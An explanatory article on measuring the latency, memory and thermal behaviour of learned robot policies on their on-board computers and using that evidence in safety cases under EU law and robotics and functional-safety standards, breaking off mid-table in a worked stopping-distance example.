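# Testing learned robot policies on their target hardware and using the results in a safety case

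## Learned robot policies, on-board computers and safety cases

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movement commands. Engineers train it on recorded demonstrations, in simulation or on both, and then install it on a robot, usually on a small computer inside the body. The robot's safety then depends on that computer as well as on the network. A correct command can arrive too late to be useful, and a chip that overheats or runs out of memory can stop producing commands. To check for these failures, developers test the policy on the target hardware, meaning the computer, cooling, power supply and sensors that will ship in the robot. They then use the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

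### One control cycle

A control cycle starts when a camera exposes an image. The sensor reads the image out and the camera hardware writes it to memory, where software can read it together with the latest joint angles. At 30 frames a second, a new image comes every 33 ms, so an event in front of the robot may be that old before the policy has any data about it.

The policy call comes next. Its parts are easiest to see in vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open VLAs on two robot-class computers and split each call into seven parts. The main processor (CPU) prepares the images and the instruction. A transfer moves them to the graphics chip (GPU), where a vision encoder turns the images into tokens, a language model processes all the tokens in one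 pass, and an action generator produces the commands. The CPU then converts these into the robot's own format. The seventh part is the remaining time, such as the time Python code takes to hand work from one stage to the next. Timing starts when the observation is already in the computer and stops when the commands are there. This excludes camera exposure and motor response, so a latency figure of this kind is always shorter than the delay between an event and the robot's reaction.

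The output is nearly always a position. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of robot learning, put the usual rate at 5 to 50 targets a second, each a set of joint angles or a pose for the hand. Faster loops underneath supply the force. A joint servo, running at up to 1,000 Hz, compares the target with the measured angle and computes a torque, commonly as

torque = K_p × (target angle − measured angle) − K_d × joint velocity

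with fixed gains K_p and K_d. A faster loop still sets the motor current that yields this torque, and the joint moves.

The torque grows with the error, whatever caused it. As Zhang and Deng point out, the servo cannot distinguish an intended contact from an obstacle, and it pushes until something yields or a limit trips. If the policy stops sending new targets, the servo holds the last one at full stiffness unless the designers have provided otherwise. This is harmless for a gripper above an empty table, but an arm pressing on someone's hand keeps pressing, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over.

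### Small networks, large models and action chunks

Walking policies are small networks. The humanoid controller in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, with a few hundred thousand parameters. It uses a motion sensor and the joint encoders but no camera, and runs on board at 50 Hz above a 500 Hz joint controller. *HuMBLE* (2026) also uses 50 Hz on every robot it covers. Such networks need little computing time. In *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025), one call takes 3.2 ms of a 20 ms cycle on an ordinary eight-core processor.

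VLAs have no such slack. The models that Xu and colleagues timed have between 0.45 and 8 billion parameters, and one call took from 77 ms to 6.3 s on the faster of the two computers. Zhang and Deng give 50 to 300 ms as the usual range, or 3 to 20 calls a second. The time per call depends little on model size and mainly on how many times the action generator has to run, since each run must wait for the one before. Models that use flow matching start from random numbers and refine them into a movement over a fixed number of steps. Others produce all the actions in a single pass. The slowest generate actions token by token, as a chatbot generates text, and some generate a passage of reasoning first.

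All of these are too slow for a servo that needs a new target every 20 ms, so most VLAs produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, from one call. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) gives the example of π0, a widely used VLA that takes 76 ms to generate actions on a desktop graphics card, or almost four control steps at 50 Hz. If each call produced one command, the robot would have a new target for only one step in four. A chunk of 50 commands covers one second.

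The drawback is that later actions in a chunk are based on old observations. The command age is the time since the capture of the observation behind the command now being executed. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) defines the execution horizon as the number of actions the robot carries out before the next call. If the robot waits out the 76 ms and then executes all 50 actions, the command age is 76 ms when the first action starts and 76 + 49 × 20 = 1,056 ms when the last one starts. With a horizon of 10, the last action starts at a command age of 256 ms, but the robot has to stop for 76 ms after every 200 ms of movement. Until the next chunk arrives, a hand that enters the robot's path has no effect on the plan, and the only response comes from the servo, which keeps the robot on its planned course.

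Stopping for every call makes a robot slow and jerky. To avoid stopping, the robot can compute the next chunk while the current one is still running and switch as soon as it is ready. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how doing only this causes enough jitter at the joins to hurt task performance, because nothing forces the new chunk to continue from where the old one has got to. Real-time chunking reduces the problem by freezing the actions that will run during the call and generating the rest to fit them. VLASH instead predicts where the robot will be when the call finishes and plans from there. Both methods need a figure for how long the call takes. If the call takes longer than that on a hot or busy chip, the robot has already moved past the point where the new chunk was meant to join.

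Some designs put a second network between the slow model and the servo. *Helix*, a VLA that the humanoid-robot company Figure announced in 2025, pairs a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model running at 7 to 9 Hz with an 80-million-parameter network running at 200 Hz, each on its own on-board GPU. The slow model writes a summary of the goal to shared memory, and the fast network reads the newest summary. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a 10-million-parameter network at 1,000 Hz for balance. Such layers make movement smooth, but they can also hide a fault. If the slow model stalls, the robot may keep moving fluently toward an out-of-date goal, so a tester has to measure the age of the data at each layer.

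### The computer inside the robot

A typical robot computer has a CPU and GPU that share memory in one compact module, whereas a desktop graphics card has its own memory and a large fan. NVIDIA's *Edge Computing* page lists two current examples of these modules. The Jetson T5000 has 14 CPU cores and 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 273 GB/s, and its power can be set between 40 and 130 W. The smaller T4000 has 12 CPU cores and 64 GB of memory with the same bandwidth, and its power can be set between 40 and 70 W.

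Sharing memory has effects that a speed test of the model alone will miss. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) surveys them ("edge" means computers outside the data center). A 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes 14 GB, which is nearly all the memory some smaller modules have left after the operating system and camera buffers. Bandwidth runs short even where capacity is sufficient, because cameras write images through the same memory channels the GPU uses to read the model's weights, and the hardware often gives the cameras priority. The survey cites diffusion policies that slowed from about 30 updates a second to between 6 and 12 under realistic sensor traffic.

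Power and heat also couple the parts. The motors and computer draw on one battery, and on a drone another 10 to 15 W of computing can shorten a flight by several minutes. The CPU and GPU also share a path for their heat. When the GPU is under heavy load for long enough, the chip throttles, meaning it lowers its clock speed to prevent overheating. This may also slow the CPU, which runs the sensor drivers and often the control loop, even though its own workload has not changed. Grover and colleagues cite losses of up to 60 percent of a chip's cold-start throughput, and planning steps that stretched from a few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds. These numbers come from different studies on different machines, so they show that the effects are large but can't be used to predict their size on any particular robot.

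The survey sorts the programs that compete for this hardware into five classes.

| Workload | Main bottleneck | Typical failure on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| VLA policies | Memory traffic, as the chip rereads the weights for each token | Latency spikes when sensor data compete for the same memory |
| Diffusion policies | Sustained computation and heat | Too few updates a second, then throttling |
| Vision encoders and multimodal language models | Bursts of work with each new image | Peaks in memory use and power |
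| 3D and lidar encoders | Scattered memory access | An underused GPU, with waits between CPU and GPU |
| Fusion of several sensors | Scheduling and synchronization | Parts that meet their limits alone and miss them together |

The table's entry for diffusion policies does not hold in every case. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, but when Xu and colleagues profiled two optimized flow-matching VLAs on a Jetson built around the T5000, memory bandwidth limited the refinement steps. Each step handles only 10 to 41 tokens, so the GPU spends more time fetching weights than calculating with them. The table is a good guide to what to look for, but developers still have to profile their own policy on the chip it will run on. The last row is the most relevant to test design. If a team tests the camera pipeline, policy and control loop only separately, all three can pass even though the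 complete robot misses its deadlines.

### Why policies run on board, and why data-center results do not carry over

A server could run the policy instead, and would often be faster. In the cases that Jiang and colleagues modeled, even a desktop graphics card reached over Wi-Fi was usually faster than the robot's own computer. The robot's computer was faster only when the cellular connection was slow or the data center was distant. Their model gives Wi-Fi 6 a fixed base delay of 3.5 ms, but Grover and colleagues report round trips of 30 to 80 ms, with occasional much longer delays caused by lost packets and queues. Throughput depends on the typical delay, but a safety argument has to bound the worst one, and ordinary Wi-Fi offers no dependable bound. Xu and colleagues also cite patchy coverage and camera images that are too private to send off the robot. A common compromise is to run high-level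 reasoning on a server and keep everything that needs a quick response on board.

Developers still train and first test their policies on data-center hardware, and it is tempting to scale those timings down. The arithmetic shows why this fails. Each operation in a network takes at least as long as the slower of two jobs:

time = max(operations ÷ arithmetic speed, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The action generator of π0 has about 300 million parameters (0.6 GB), and the GPU reads them in each of ten refinement steps. At 270 GB/s, roughly the bandwidth of the Jetson Thor, the ten reads take 22 ms. An NVIDIA B100 in a data center has a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s and takes 0.75 ms. Jiang and colleagues predict that the whole policy can run 19 times a second on the Thor and 314 times a second on the B100.

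By the same predictions, the B100 is 11 times faster than the Thor on the language model, 15 times on the vision encoder and 29 times on the action generator, so no single factor converts times on one machine to times on the other. Arithmetic limits the language model and the vision encoder on the B100, but memory limits every stage on the Thor, so a change that speeds up the policy in the data center may not speed it up on the robot. Speed also depends on software. π0 takes the 76 ms quoted above on a desktop card, while a hand-tuned version takes 37 ms with three cameras on the same type of card. The B100 and Thor predictions assume ideal software on an otherwise idle machine, without camera traffic, throttling or a draining battery.

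A policy's training can also depend on the timing of the robot's hardware. Figure trained the Helix policy with a delay between the inputs of its two networks, set to match the delay on the finished robot. If a different computer changes that delay, the policy runs under conditions it was not trained for.

### What a safety case is

Measurements on the target hardware can support a claim that a robot is safe, but someone has to make the argument in a form that others can check. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) describes a safety case as one kind of assurance case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. A safety case for a robot that moves crates in a fenced warehouse aisle therefore does not cover the same robot in a hospital corridor.

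Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, lays such an argument out as a diagram. It has six main elements. A goal is a claim, written as a sentence that can be true or false. A strategy describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals supporting it. A solution points to an item of evidence. Context fixes the scope or the meaning of terms, an assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving it, and a justification gives the reason for choosing a particular claim or strategy. A minimal branch takes three lines:

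- Goal G1: The arm stops before it touches a person who enters its work area.
- Goal G2: The stop command reaches the motors within 100 ms of detection.
- Solution Sn1: Stop-latency log from the shipping computer at 40 °C.

Sn1 supports G2, and G2 supports G1. G2 alone does not establish G1, although the branch presents it as sufficient. The sensor also has to detect the person, and the brakes have to stop the arm in the remaining distance. A strategy such as "argument over each step from detection to standstill" would require those missing goals. Context would specify the tasks and speeds that the claim covers. An assumption might be that people approach no faster than a brisk walk, and a justification would explain why the limit is 100 ms and not 200 ms. Under the standard's rules, an assumption attached to G1 applies to everything beneath it, so if people run, the whole branch is in doubt.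 A solution may not make a claim, so "all latency tests passed" belongs in a goal, where a reviewer can dispute it.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. Other notations divide a safety case into similar parts. For example, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses claims, arguments and evidence.

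Teams often use other documents in place of a safety case. A test report records what a team ran, on which configuration, and the results. It can serve as Sn1, but it does not establish whether 100 ms was the right limit or whether the robot will ever be hotter than 40 °C. A certificate is a statement by an outside body that a product met a named standard when the body examined it. The law may require a certificate, but the certificate covers only what the standard covers, so one for the brakes does not cover the timing of the policy.

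A benchmark score is even less direct evidence for a safety case. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. The score does not distinguish dropping a sponge from hitting someone's hand. It may also leave out the policy's computing time, since a simulator can pause the scene while the policy computes. Xu and colleagues chose their 18 models, including the one that needed 6.3 s per call, partly for strong results on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks.

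Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, also call safety cases living documents because they have to change with the system. AI makes this upkeep harder. Lee and colleagues note that many AI products depend on models that a supplier can alter without notice, so the developer cannot freeze the version that the case describes. A maker that installs the weights in the robot and controls the updates avoids that problem. But it still faces another difficulty they raise, which is that nobody wrote a full specification of what the network does, and developers discover much of its behavior only by testing.

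## Which laws and standards apply, and what evidence they ask for

In early December 2026, the main safety law for robots sold in the European Union is still the Machinery Directive of 2006. A new Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Makers also follow technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Much of the guidance on AI is still in draft. These documents require the maker to keep faults and stresses from endangering people, but none of them sets a limit on the latency, memory use or temperature of a computer that runs a learned policy. The maker has to work out what the requirement means for the computer.

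### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies directly in every member state from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but a corrigendum changed the date. BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, explains in *The new European Machinery Regulation* that there is no transitional period. The old Directive covers robots put on the market up to 19 January 2027, and the Regulation covers those put on the market later. EU-OSHA's official summary, *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, lists the exclusions, which include machines built for research and used temporarily in a laboratory. A trial in a customer's warehouse would not obviously qualify for that exclusion.

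Annex III of the Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements. It does not mention neural networks, but several requirements affect the computer that runs one:

- The control system must withstand the operating stresses and outside influences it will meet, which for a robot can include a hot day and a blocked air vent.
- A fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not create a hazardous situation.
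- An interruption or fluctuation in the power supply must not create one either, so a dip in battery voltage that restarts the computer matters.
- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command, and protective devices must keep working or trigger a stop.
- The machine must be able to identify, at any time, the installed software that it needs to operate safely.

These requirements cover late commands and throttling only by implication. If a hot chip delays a policy's commands by 300 ms and the arm can then hit someone, the maker has failed to deal with an operating stress. But the delay may only reduce productivity if a separate sensor always stops the arm in time. Annex III mentions overheating as a danger in itself, alongside fire, and not as a cause of slow computing.

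The maker must also compile technical documentation that gives the protective measure and any remaining risk for each applicable requirement, and includes reports of the tests that verified conformity. If safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the maker must, where appropriate, describe the system's capabilities and limitations and how the developers tested and validated it. This documentation provides much of the information needed for a safety case, but the Regulation does not require the maker to connect it in an argument.

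Makers assess most machines themselves. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts. A notified body, an independent organization that a member state has approved for the task, must take part in assessing products in Part A. Part B includes conventional devices that detect people and logic units that carry out safety functions. Makers can assess these products themselves if they fully apply harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonized standard is one that the EU has requested and cited in its Official Journal. A product that meets it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

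Part A includes safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines with such systems built in. For a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system, not the complete robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The guidance does not explain how to separate a learned system from the processor, cooling and power supply it shares with the robot's other software. Certificates issued under the old Directive remain valid until they expire. However, a product that now also needs an AI assessment requires a supplementary certificate, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

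### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Makers usually freeze a network before release, so its weights do not change during use. If a frozen network still counts as self-evolving, a notified body must assess it whenever it performs a safety function; otherwise, this rule does not apply.

The dispute matters only for networks that perform a safety function, such as one the robot relies on to recognize people and slow down. A policy that moves crates while a separate laser scanner stops the arm near people is outside Part A on either reading.

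Several passages suggest that the drafters had in mind machines that learn in use. The risk assessment must cover hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behavior during its life, and another rule restricts changes during the machine's "learning phase". Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, treats "intended evolution" as a term for self-learning, but notes that the Regulation does not explain how the behavior evolves. Mahler gives the example of a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles as it encounters more of them.

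The broader reading is based on the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. Recital 54 gives data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network can have all four. Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network arguably meets the first condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the second, because nobody programmed its responses in the usual sense.

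Intertek (2025), a testing company that sells AI assessments, concludes that networks frozen after training are covered, including those trained by reinforcement learning. It cites no ruling or official guidance. *Machine head* (Murphy, 2026), by an in-house lawyer at the automation company Pilz, also takes the wording to cover AI-based safety systems, but does not discuss frozen networks.

The narrow reading fits the word "self-evolving" better, and the broad one fits the reasons given in recital 54. The notified bodies' guidance of May 2026 does not settle which is correct. The European Commission is preparing an official guide to the Regulation that will cover AI, and IBF Solutions, which publishes information on machinery safety, reported that it was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. The guide will not be binding. When the Commission's expert group discussed an unclear rule on seat belts,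 member states warned that courts would follow the legal text whatever the guide said.

A maker who relies on the narrow reading could therefore end up selling robots without a compulsory certificate. Following the broad reading takes more time and adds assessment fees. The general requirements on hardware faults, operating stresses and power apply to the robot under either reading.

### How the amended AI Act treats machinery

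The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the European Union's AI Act. Until then, a robot with a high-risk AI system was due to come under detailed requirements in both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The amendment moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that section, and they don't include the detailed requirements for high-risk systems.

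The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the wording. The additions must reflect the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, documentation, human oversight and robustness. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. A maker should then no longer need a separate assessment under each law, though the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

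The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to faults, and it requires their technical documentation to describe the hardware on which they will run. It sets no limits on response time, memory or temperature.

Under the amended AI Act, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A policy that controls a heavy arm could therefore count as a safety component even if its only job is to move crates. Mahler explains that under the original Act, a safety component in a machine was high-risk only if the machinery rules also required third-party assessment. If that condition still holds, the dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" will also affect which robots have to meet the new requirements.

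Standards for AI in machinery are further behind. Minutes from the European Commission (2025) show that it asked Europe's standards bodies in January 2025 to develop standards for AI-powered safety features. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonized standard under the Machinery Regulation yet addressed AI. The Commission has been reviewing about 670 older standards and plans to restrict their legal effect where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. A maker that follows an older robot standard in full may therefore get no presumption of conformity for a learned safety function. Until machinery standards on AI exist, makers can use harmonized standards under the AI Act for high-risk systems.

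### Standards for robots and their control functions

ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the main standard for industrial robots. In the 2025 edition, Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers its application and the work cell around it. The standard sets requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops and speed monitoring. The maker also has to state how long the robot takes to stop and how far it travels while stopping. Neither part has specific requirements for learned policies. The program that chooses the movements can be written by a person or learned by a network, as long as the safety functions limit or stop the robot whatever the program commands.

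ISO 13849 grades safety functions by performance level, from *a*, the lowest, to *e*. Level *d*, which is common on industrial robots, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. That is about 114 years of continuous operation, too long to measure directly, so makers calculate the rate from component failure rates, the amount of redundancy and the share of faults the system detects. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), similarly grades functions using four safety integrity levels (SILs).

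These rates count random hardware failures, such as a broken transistor. The timing and heat problems of a learned policy are mostly systematic failures, which follow from a definite cause and disappear only when someone changes the design, the manufacturing process or the way people use the system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, takes this definition from IEC 61508. If a policy misses its deadline whenever the chip is hot and two cameras are streaming, every robot of that build is likely to miss it in the same conditions. A low calculated failure rate is no evidence against such a fault, so the evidence has to come from design analysis and from tests under the worst combination of conditions.

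IEC 61508 comes closest to naming the tests needed on target hardware. The software part of its 2010 edition highly recommends testing response times and memory constraints at every safety integrity level (SIL). The hardware part includes measures against rising temperature and unstable supply voltage. The standard applies to systems that carry out a safety function, so it does not cover a policy that only moves crates. The same edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC note that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it.

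### AI inside a safety function, or a safety function around the AI

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information and no requirements. Its scope separates two uses of AI that need different evidence. One is AI inside a safety function, for example a network that detects people in camera images and triggers a stop of the arm. If the network misses someone or detects them too late, the protection fails. The other is a conventional safety function that guards an AI-controlled machine, for example a laser scanner wired to a safety controller that cuts the arm's speed whatever the policy commands. The scanner, the controller and the brakes have to meet the functional-safety standard, and the policy can make mistakes as long as the guard can deal with them. The scope also covers AI that engineers use to design safety functions.

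The report divides these uses more finely into usage levels:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system and able to make its decisions automatically | A network that detects people and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system but unable to make its decisions automatically | A network that checks a safety sensor for signs of wear |
| B1, B2 | A tool used only in development, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions about the function under development | A tool that generates or reviews the code of a stop function |
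| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A policy whose fast movements make the scanner stop the arm more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it | A policy on its own computer, with a guard that has separate sensors and power |

The difference between C and D depends heavily on hardware. Suppose a maker saves money by running a conventional stop program, which contains no AI, on the same module as the policy. The two then share memory bandwidth, power and cooling, so a burst of computation by the policy can delay the stop program or heat the chip until it throttles. A claim of level D therefore needs evidence that the stop program stays separate from the policy at full load, at high temperatures and on a low battery. The choice between the two architectures depends on the robot's hazards.

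TR 5469 also sorts the AI technology itself into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but other known methods can compensate. No such methods are known for Class III. A VLA with billions of parameters probably belongs in Class III for now, which is a strong reason to keep it out of the safety function.

The report also covers AI hardware, how to test a network's vulnerability to random hardware faults, and the optimization and compression often used to fit a model onto a robot's computer. It does not set limits for a robot policy in any of these areas.

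A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is due to develop this guidance further. Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2. Part 2 keeps TR 5469's three uses of AI and adds the effect of security threats on safety. The examples are in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, which is its last recorded stage. A maker can use these drafts to prepare, but can't use them to claim conformity with a published specification.

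### Robots that have to balance

Most machine safety rules are based on the assumption that a stopped machine is safe. A fixed arm with brakes can hold its position when it loses power, but a two-legged robot falls. The Machinery Regulation partly allows for this. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements, and an operational stop can leave the motors powered if the machine monitors the stopped state. But the regulation has no specific rules for a robot that needs a working computer to stay upright.

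ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to set safety requirements for robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it does not cover severe conditions such as extreme climates and freezers. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft open for consultation. A draft at that stage normally still has to go through a wider round of comments and a final vote.

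The learned policy is harder to separate from the safety function in these robots. If a network controls balance and the computer running it stalls, the robot can fall on someone even though every emergency stop works. The maker then needs either evidence about the timing, power supply and recovery of the balance controller, or a simpler controller that can lower the robot to the ground.

### UL 4600, a standard built around a safety case

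UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and written mainly for vehicles without a human driver. It is the only instrument here that makes a safety case its central requirement. The developer must present claims, arguments and evidence, and an independent assessor checks them. The standard lists many topics that the developer must cover in the case or give a reason for leaving out. These include machine learning and the timing of perception and planning software, but the developer must choose and justify the limits.

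The maker of a warehouse robot does not have to use UL 4600, and much of the standard's detail concerns roads. It is still a useful checklist because, unlike the Machinery Regulation, it requires a team to explain why a test result is good enough. It does not prescribe one way to build the safety argument, so a team can combine it with a method such as AMLAS, which the University of York developed for machine-learned components.

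### Aviation's separate check on the target

Civil aviation has gone further than robotics in distinguishing a trained model from the model that runs on the product. A joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is drafting ED-324, a development process for machine learning in aircraft. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes the process using public material about the unpublished draft.

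The process is a W made of two V-shaped cycles. In the first, engineers design and train the model, then verify properties such as accuracy and robustness. They then write a precise description of the model that contains everything needed to run it and nothing that concerns only training. In the second, other engineers implement that description on the aircraft's computer and verify that the implementation reproduces the trained model. Valot and colleagues call the result the target model, which includes the hardware, the software platform and its configuration as well as the network. Changing the chip or compiler therefore changes what is being verified, even if the weights are identical.

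Developers could repeat every earlier test on the target, or reproduce the training software's exact behavior there, which Valot and colleagues consider very costly. They propose a cheaper method that limits how far the outputs of the trained model and the model on the target may differ. Matching outputs do not show that the outputs arrive in time, but ED-12C, the established guidance for aircraft software, also applies to the implementation and already covers worst-case execution time and memory use.

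ED-324 would not transfer directly to robots. It covers models trained offline on labeled examples, so it fits a policy that imitates recorded demonstrations better than a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning. It also covers only functions whose failure would have minor or major effects, the less critical end of aviation's scale. Even for these functions, under the draft, results from the training computer are not sufficient evidence about the aircraft. No published robot standard has an equivalent rule for learned policies.

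| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Evidence asked for | Safety case required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, protective measures and test reports covering faults, operating stresses and power failure; outside assessment of "self-evolving" safety functions | No, but technical documentation is compulsory |
| EU AI Act, as amended | In force; most high-risk duties for machinery move to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 | To be set by the Commission; likely to include risk management, robustness, logs and a description of the hardware | No |
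| ISO 10218:2025 | Published, voluntary | Performance of safety functions; stopping time and distance | No |
| ISO 13849 | Published, voluntary | Calculated rate of dangerous failures, fault detection and validation of safety functions | No |
| IEC 61508 | Published, voluntary | Failure rates and control of systematic faults; tests of response time and memory for safety software | No |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft at last record | Not final; will cover hazards of robots that balance actively | Not settled |
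| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Published, information only | None required; suggests methods according to how the robot uses AI | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development; comments on the draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026 | Not final | Not settled |
| UL 4600 | Published, voluntary | Claims, arguments and evidence, including on timing, with independent assessment | Yes |
| ED-324 (aviation) | Draft | Verification of the trained model, then of its implementation on the target | Not as its central requirement |

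## Turning hazards into limits that can be tested

The laws and standards set no limit on how late a command may be, so the maker has to derive one by working backward from the harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, suits late and missing commands because it treats accidents as failures of control rather than looking only for broken parts. The main guide is Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018).

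### From a loss to an unsafe command

The analysis starts with losses, such as the death or injury of a person, and then lists the hazards that could lead to them. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) adapts the method to policies trained by reinforcement learning and repeats the handbook's criteria for a hazard, which is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment and that the designers want to prevent. For example, "the robot moves toward a person with too little room to stop" is a hazard. "The chip overheats" describes only one component, so it is not a hazard, though it may cause one.

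The analysts next draw the control structure, which maps every controller, its commands and the feedback it receives. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the Mars Polar Lander to explain why feedback matters. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded during the descent, and the footpad sensors sent a brief signal. The computer mistook this signal for a touchdown and shut off the engines, so the lander hit the ground at about 80 km/h. Every component had worked as designed. A late stop command can cause an accident in the same way, because the robot acts on old information.

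Thomas lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. It may be missing when safety requires it, or given when it causes danger. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may also end too soon or last too long. The table shows the three most relevant to computing faults, using the example of a wheeled warehouse robot with one arm. A VLA controls the wheels, arm and gripper as the robot carries crates between shelves.

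| Command | Missing | Too late | Held too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the wheels | The robot drives into a person | Braking starts with too little room left | The robot blocks an aisle or an exit |
| Move the arm to a new position | The servo holds the old position and may press on someone | The arm enters a space that was empty in an older image | The arm keeps pushing after the crate meets the shelf |
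| Close the gripper | The arm lifts and the crate falls | The arm starts to lift before the grip is firm | The arm pulls on a crate that should stay on the shelf |

The analysts then look for causes of each unsafe command, such as a hot chip, full memory or a lost message, and write a requirement that forbids it. For late commands, Thomas's template is that a controller shall provide a command within F seconds of an event G. Both F and G must be chosen carefully, as a recent example shows.

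*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), presented at an MIT workshop in March, gives an STPA analysis from Amazon Robotics of a warehouse robot that carries goods at up to 2.0 m/s. The proposal is still in development. The loss is a worker's injury or death, and the hazard is contact or near-contact with the robot. The robot must therefore always stay farther from people than its braking distance. One unsafe command is a stop issued too late when a person is inside that distance. In one scenario, 50 robots run in a system designed for 20, and latency rises from 22 to 180 ms although nothing has failed. In another, 15 people and 8 robots are present, and total latency reaches 116 ms although every component is within its specification. Negri requires the system to issue a stop command within 100 ms of detecting the person in 95 percent of cases, and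 within 150 ms in all cases.

This limit is specific enough for a test to pass or fail, but it has gaps. One stop command in 20 may take longer than 100 ms, so the distance calculation has to use 150 ms. At full speed, the extra 50 ms adds 10 cm. The limit also excludes the time that the perception software needs to detect the person, because timing starts at detection. In the analysis, an AI latency of 150 ms is unsafe, yet the existing motion controller is expected to meet the limit. Both can be true if the delay arises before detection, but then a test against the limit would not measure that delay. Under a separate requirement, the system only has to detect 98 percent of hazards. For the other 2 percent, the stop command may never come, and a timing test that starts at detection would not count those cases.

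A safer choice for G is the moment when the person comes into view. F then has to cover everything from the camera to the brakes.

### The illustrative robot's stopping distance

The illustrative robot drives at 1.0 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². As it passes the end of a shelf, a person standing still comes into view 0.60 m ahead. This distance is the clearance. The policy starts a call every 100 ms, using a new image each time, and the robot carries out a new stop command as soon as it arrives instead of finishing the old action chunk. The distance it needs is

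stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Braking takes 1.0² ÷ 4 = 0.25 m. The remaining 0.35 m of clearance gives a reaction budget of 350 ms at 1.0 m/s.

In the worst case, the person comes into view just after the camera captures an image, so the reaction time includes a full period between calls.

| Step | Normal | Throttled |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | 100 ms | 225 ms |
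| Camera delay | 33 ms | 33 ms |
| Inference | 90 ms | 225 ms |
| Messaging | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Actuator delay | 20 ms | 20 ms |
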